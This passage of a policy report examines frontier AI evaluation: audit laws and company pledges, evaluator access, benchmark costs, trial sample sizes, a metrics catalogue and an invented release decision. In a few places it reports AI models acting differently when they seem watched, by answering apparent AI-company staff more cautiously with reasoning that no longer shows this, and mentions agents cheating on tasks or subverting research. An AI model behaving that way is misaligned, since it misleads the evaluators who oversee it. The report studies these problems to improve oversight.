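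Publishing a short response to each finding would be an easy improvement. When a flaw is serious, the evaluator should also be able to repeat the test. AISI couldn't do this with GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

### What laws and commitments require

NPR reported in September 2026 that no law required outside evaluations. Illinois SB 315 would require them starting in 2028. Most of the other measures are voluntary, give regulators powers they may choose not to use, or regulate auditors instead of developers.

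| Measure | What it provides | Must anyone check a metric? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Practices first, and metrics only where the audit's scope includes them |
| California SB 813, as drafted in 2025 | State-approved private bodies that certify AI models whose developers volunteer | Not directly, since the bodies would choose the tests |
| California AB 1405, as drafted in 2025 | A public register of AI auditors | No |
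| EU AI Act | The European Commission may evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint experts to do so | It may, but doesn't have to |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time | Evaluators test the model, but need not recheck the developer's own figures |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Six companies pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | No, only safety practices |
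| September 2026 pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI give outside evaluators employee-like access | No, the parties agree the scope |

The EU has the strongest powers to check a disputed score. The Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, to investigate a serious risk or to check compliance when a developer's documents aren't enough. Even if the Commission rarely reruns a test, the possibility gives developers a reason to report results accurately.

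An audit requirement can also be too narrow to matter. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, whose narrow scope appears to have kept it from meaningfully changing employers' behaviour. Under a frontier AI law, an auditor could confirm that a company ran every test its policy required without checking whether the tests were any good.

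The September pledges went further than the White House accord on access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. He also promised them a right to publish, subject to redactions of security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access".

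In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and can set its own priorities within the access they agreed on. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Both could therefore find errors in OpenAI's metrics, though neither the accord nor the pledges required this.

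The programme doesn't match Altman's promise. A researcher quoted in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on its approved list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and finds it plausible that it fulfils those commitments, but thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating from the stronger pledge.

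### Can auditors keep pace?

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release, and that he expects this to get worse. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* also finds that outside evaluators lack the time and access for rigorous testing. Staffing is another obstacle. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because only someone with the same expertise can check a developer's work.

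Models are also becoming harder to test. Researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. An evaluator using a company account might therefore see slightly safer behaviour than the public does. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning does not.

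Others think evaluations are still informative. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Conrad Stosz of Transluce considers evaluation results among the best available evidence about safety, though he can't say whether they are sufficient.

Auditors will probably fall further behind if they mainly test finished models just before release. Company practices change more slowly than models, so an auditor who knows how a developer logs its tests and counts its incidents doesn't have to start again with each model. *Frontier AI auditing* recommends combining periodic reviews of those practices with extra checks after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Automated monitoring is the least proven of these, since METR found AI agents often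 unreliable when it used them to read transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in.

Chiodo would also sample how models behave when they don't detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling AI interactions can't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors need tests for harms that haven't occurred yet, but samples from real use could show whether a model that does well in tests also behaves well outside them.

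## What does each kind of measure cost, and how should a set be chosen?

An audit team with an expert for every role, as Chiodo recommends, would be expensive, and the audit is only one part of what a metric costs. Someone also has to build the tasks, pay people to attempt them as a baseline, run the model, score the results and keep the tasks up to date. Waiting for the result can also delay a decision.

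An evaluator pays for tasks and baselines once, but for runs and scoring every time it tests a model:

cost per result = (tasks + baselines + upkeep) ÷ number of results + runs + scoring + audit + delay

If the tasks, baselines and upkeep cost $100,000, the cost per model is $50,000 when the evaluator tests two models and $5,000 when it tests 20.

Most of the available prices are for runs and scoring. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for more than a dozen benchmarks. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists what one pass over each of five agent benchmarks cost in June 2026. The table combines these prices with figures from earlier sections. Where it has no price, it indicates the work or time involved.

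| Cost | Figures |
|---|---|
| Building tasks | No price found. PaperBench, in which agents replicate 20 research papers, has a marking scheme with 8,316 criteria |
| Human baselines | At least $50 an hour for METR's programmers. RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, used 71 attempts by experts |
| Model runs | $64 to $2,270 for one pass over a software or assistant benchmark, and about $8,000 for PaperBench |
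| Scoring | $1,320 for PaperBench with a cheap AI judge, or about $16,600 with a more expensive one |
| Audit | No price found. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified |
| Upkeep | No price found. Epoch AI corrected or deleted 147 FrontierMath problems in one revision |
| Delay | No price found. The 2025 laboratory trial took eight weeks, and its results came out about six months later |

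Even the cost of runs can be hard to find. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked METR for its benchmarking costs, METR told him the question was not straightforward. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, isn't detailed enough to show what each run cost. A speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year.

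### Output and efficiency measures

For long tasks, the human baseline can cost far more than running the model. RE-Bench gives people and agents up to 8 hours on each of its seven tasks. If all 71 expert attempts had lasted 8 hours at $50 an hour, the wages would have been $28,400. Hugging Face puts the computing hardware for one pass by a model at $140 to $840. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon at roughly 3% of the cost of using people.

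Auditing a benchmark can also cost more than running a model on it. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified involved at least 828 reviews. If each review took an hour and reviewers were paid $50 an hour, the reviews would have cost $41,400, more than 40 times the price of running a frontier model once on all 500 problems. An evaluator on a tight budget will be tempted to save on baselines and audits, but the score can't be interpreted without them.

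Runs become expensive when evaluators repeat them. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents under standard conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 a run at the September 2025 prices given in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). Running everything eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000.

Long hacking tasks can cost much more per run. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for its older Claude Opus 4.1. At that price, an attempt that used the full allowance would cost at least $1,500 before any discount for reused text, and ten would cost at least $15,000.

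Higher spending doesn't guarantee better elicitation. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent scored 40% at a cost of $1,577, while another, which used a different model and software, scored 42% for $171. A developer's claim that it spent heavily on a dangerous-capability test is therefore weak evidence that the test brought out the model's full ability.

An efficiency measure adds little to the cost of an output measure, because the evaluator only has to record the time, tokens and price of runs it is already doing. A budget curve may not need separate runs either. If the agent doesn't know its budget, the evaluator can tell from one long run whether it would have succeeded with a smaller budget.

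Scoring with a program can cost almost nothing, but the scores may be too high. METR found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

#### Cheaper runs

Evaluators can reduce the cost of runs by using fewer tasks or stopping runs early. According to Hugging Face, evaluators can cut the computing cost of some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, keeping just the tasks solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts cuts the cost by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. This is a poor way to shorten a test of dangerous capability, because it removes the tasks that hardly any model has solved, where a first success would matter most.

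Shi and colleagues trained a program to predict from an agent's behaviour whether the agent will succeed, and to stop the run once the prediction's confidence is high enough. On SWE-bench Verified, the program stopped about 35% of runs early, and its predictions for those runs were 95% accurate. Stopping early saved about a third of the input tokens and changed each agent's score by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

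These savings would be useful for routine comparisons between versions. They are riskier for a release decision, because the program learns from older agents. If a new model could recover from a situation in which older ones always failed, the program would still record a failure, and a safety test should detect that kind of change. Stopping early also cuts off the part of the transcript in which an agent might cheat or go beyond its authorised targets.

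### Why outcome measures cost the most

An uplift trial needs enough people to distinguish a real effect from chance. The standard approximation is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real). Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% requires about 430 people in each group (7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025).

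| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 3,900 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 730 |
| 5% | 20% | 72 | 120 |
| 20% | 40% | 78 | 130 |

The last column uses the stricter threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new causal claims. That threshold requires a trial about 70% larger.

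The 2025 laboratory trial had 153 participants. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 19% and 40%. The formula gives about 70 people per group for those rates, so their plan was reasonable. But only about 6% of participants completed the core tasks. With a success rate of 5% in the control group, a trial of that size could reliably detect only a rise to about 20% or more.

The same formula applies to comparisons between two AI agents, so 430 independent attempts by each would also be enough to distinguish 5% from 10%. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average cost per run, those 860 runs would cost about $1,600. Paying 860 people $20 an hour to spend 100 hours each in a laboratory would cost $1.72 million in wages alone.

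Counting real incidents avoids paying participants, but it requires a system that detects the incidents. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of tracking AI agents' attempts to subvert a company's research as low to moderate, because the monitoring could take a lot of engineering and computing power.

### Upkeep

Most safety benchmark developers may not maintain their benchmarks. Li, Tang and colleagues (*Between Rigor and Reality*, 2026) interviewed five such developers between November 2025 and January 2026. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

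The interviewees mainly blamed cost and a lack of incentives. One had intended to maintain his benchmark but never found out whether anyone was using it. Another needed new data that was difficult to get. The one who did make updates expected AI companies to collect any prompt he published, so he estimated an "expiration date" for each dataset and treated building benchmarks as a recurring cost.

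Five people are too few to show how common this is. Even if they were a random sample, the share of developers who don't update their benchmarks could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. They also worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, so teams that test for hacking or bioweapons skills may do better. But the incentive problem probably applies more widely, because whoever builds a benchmark pays to maintain it, while others benefit too. An AI developer or regulator that relies on a metric for release decisions has a good reason to help pay for its upkeep.

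Li and colleagues also point out that the field has no agreed norms for revising or retiring benchmarks. Benchmarks have no equivalent of the version numbers that software libraries use, or of the notices that warn users when a version is out of date.

Replacing a benchmark also costs money, because the evaluator has to run some of the same models on both versions to make old and new scores comparable. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change in how the scale stretches would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models. The two comparisons in Costa's paper used six and seven. At the prices Shi and colleagues list for SWE-bench Verified, running 31 models on two versions would cost between $44,000 and $58,000.

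### A catalogue of 14 metrics

Chan and colleagues' catalogue, which the research institute GovAI published in March 2026, shows how to weigh what a metric reveals against its drawbacks. It covers 14 metrics of how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects progress and oversight. For each metric, it describes what the number would show, how feasible it is to collect, its limitations, and how sensitive the information is for the company. The table compares two of the entries.

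| | Researcher headcount | Retrospectives on defects |
|---|---|---|
| What the company records | Number and seniority of researchers in each team, and how their performance varies | Defects in a sample of AI-generated work, their severity, when staff found them and how much review the work had received |
| What it could show | A fall suggests more automation and less capacity for oversight | Whether review catches mistakes |
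| Feasibility | Moderate to high, since personnel departments already have most of the data | Low to moderate, since the company must define a defect and track which work AI produced |
| Main limitations | Funding, the labour market or a change of strategy can also move it | People may disagree about what counts as a defect, and existing checks may catch human errors better than AI ones |
| Sensitivity | Moderate to high, though outsiders can estimate some of it from sites such as LinkedIn | Moderate to high, since it could expose weak oversight |

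Headcount is easy to collect because it is what public administration calls an input, and companies already count their inputs. But it is hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable until AI can do all of it, so a company could automate most of its research while hiring more researchers.

The retrospectives are much closer to what matters for safety, provided the company reports when staff found each defect. Suppose reviewers catch 30 defects in a sample of AI-written code and users later report another 10. The next quarter, reviewers are busier and catch only 15, while users again report 10. The number of known defects has fallen from 40 to 25, which would look like an improvement if the company published only the total, but the share that escaped review has risen from 25% to 40%.

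The catalogue recommends different sets of measures for different questions. To track how automation affects oversight, it suggests that companies start with surveys of how they use AI in high-stakes decisions, records of how researchers spend their time, and lists of what AI agents may do without approval. Incident tracking takes more effort, and retrospectives take the most. To track the extent of automation, it suggests measuring headcount, the distribution of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. Governments could collect the more sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

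These recommendations don't always match the catalogue's individual entries. The catalogue lists the survey on high-stakes decisions among the most feasible starting points, but the survey's entry rates its feasibility as low to moderate, the same as retrospectives. A company should therefore make its own cost estimate before committing to a combination.

Combining metrics can also resolve ambiguities. If a growing share of a company's spending goes to computing, AI might be replacing researchers, or the company might just be training larger models. Data on how the company uses its computing power would help distinguish the two. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI's role in high-stakes decisions and the rate of defects in its work rose together.

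### A procedure for choosing

A catalogue can't determine which metrics a particular decision needs. A developer or regulator could choose them in six steps:

1. Name the decision and the options.
2. Decide which error would be worse.
3. Find the cheapest measure that could change the decision.
4. Pair it with a measure that would expose gaming.
5. Set the result that triggers a more expensive test.
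6. Set a date for retiring the metric.

The third step rules out many tests:

value of a test = chance that it changes the decision × benefit if it does − cost

A test is a waste of money for a decision if the company would do the same thing whatever the result, however accurate the test is. It might still be worth running for research. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) similarly treats choosing a coding agent as a decision with a fixed budget for testing, because a ranking may include differences in accuracy too small to be statistically reliable.

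#### An invented release decision

Suppose a company has $100,000 and three weeks to decide whether to release a model to everyone or only to vetted customers. It worries that the model could carry out an entire network attack for a criminal with no hacking skills.

If a company judges that releasing a dangerous model to everyone would be 20 times as bad as needlessly restricting a safe one, it should restrict a model when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 ÷ (1 + 20), or about 5%.

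In the cheapest useful test, the model, with its safeguards off, attacks a simulated company network that has no active defenders. Real networks are usually harder to attack, so repeated failure would be reassuring, while a success would justify further tests. A model that completes the attack 20% of the time would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. At an assumed $1,000 per attempt, the test would cost $14,000.

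The company could get a low score by using weak prompts, so it pays an outside team to make another 14 attempts with its own prompts and tools. If neither team's agent finishes in any of the 28 total attempts, the true rate is probably below about 10%, provided both set-ups are equally good. The company would then release the model to everyone.

A single completion by either team triggers the next stage. This rule will cause false alarms, since a model with a 2% completion rate would trigger it about 43% of the time. But a false alarm wastes only money and two weeks, and the company has already decided that missing a dangerous model is much worse.

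| Test | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 14 attempts by the company | Week 1 | $14,000 |
| 14 attempts by an outside team | Week 1 | $25,000 |
| Check of the tasks, scorer and transcripts | Week 1 | $10,000 |
| 300 hours of expert attacks on the safeguards | Weeks 2 and 3, if triggered | $45,000 |
| 500 harmless requests from people who defend networks | Weeks 2 and 3, if triggered | $1,000 |

The company spends $49,000 if nothing triggers the second stage and $95,000 if something does.

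Once the model has completed the attack, the company restricts it by default, and only strong evidence that the safeguards work could change that. If experts spend 300 hours without getting past the safeguards, this would rule out an average of less than about 100 hours per breakthrough, a limit the company has agreed in advance to accept. The expert attacks are paired with harmless requests, because a filter that blocked every question about security would also stop the experts.

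The company shouldn't buy a small uplift trial, because neither a large difference nor the lack of a significant one would change its decision to keep the restriction. With 20 novices in each group, the trial could detect a rise in their success rate from 10% to 50%, but detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take almost 200 people in each group. Finding no significant difference therefore wouldn't be strong enough evidence to lift the restriction, and a large difference would only confirm it.

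Finally, the company agrees to retire the simulated network after six months, or sooner if any model finishes it in more than half of its attempts. The second condition could apply quickly, since The Last Ones would have met it the month after AISI reported the first completion.

### A broad portfolio or a small set?

In August 2026, Costa proposed a much broader "measurement portfolio" with 16 kinds of evidence. They include training resources, performance at different computing budgets, reliability, long agentic tasks, safety tests, human preferences, and effects in real workplaces. Costa argues that none can replace the others and that nobody should average them into one score.

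The main argument for choosing a broad set of measures is that the public evidence depends heavily on a few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results that Costa examined, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. If METR's tasks have a bias, most of those results share it. Costa selected these records for a particular analysis, so the proportion doesn't describe the whole field.

The portfolio is designed for forecasting AI progress, where nobody knows in advance which measure will matter. A company with three weeks to make a release decision can't collect 16 kinds of evidence and doesn't need to. Between releases, though, a broad portfolio could reveal a danger that the company's usual tests don't cover, and so change what the company thinks it has to decide.

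Costa recommends repeatedly testing a fixed panel of open-weight models. This is one of the portfolio's design requirements, but it would also improve a small set of metrics. The models' weights don't change, so if their average score rises by 6 points when the evaluator updates a test, the update has probably made the test easier.

The strongest objection to using many metrics is that a developer can pick whichever one makes its model look good. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, and each of 16 independent metrics has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck. The chance that at least one does is about 33%.

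The usual advice is to fix the metrics, thresholds and decision rule in advance and publish every result, which works only if someone other than the developer can confirm when those choices were made. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes researchers who only disclose that they registered a plan from those whose plan an independent party has verified, including that it was complete and dated before data collection began. A release decision should meet the stricter standard.

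A developer that commits to its metrics in advance can still choose ones on which it expects to do well, perhaps because it has tested an earlier version of the model. An outside evaluator should therefore choose at least the paired measure. The plan should also require the evaluator's agreement before the developer replaces a test that turns out to be broken, so that the developer can't discard a test just because it dislikes the result.
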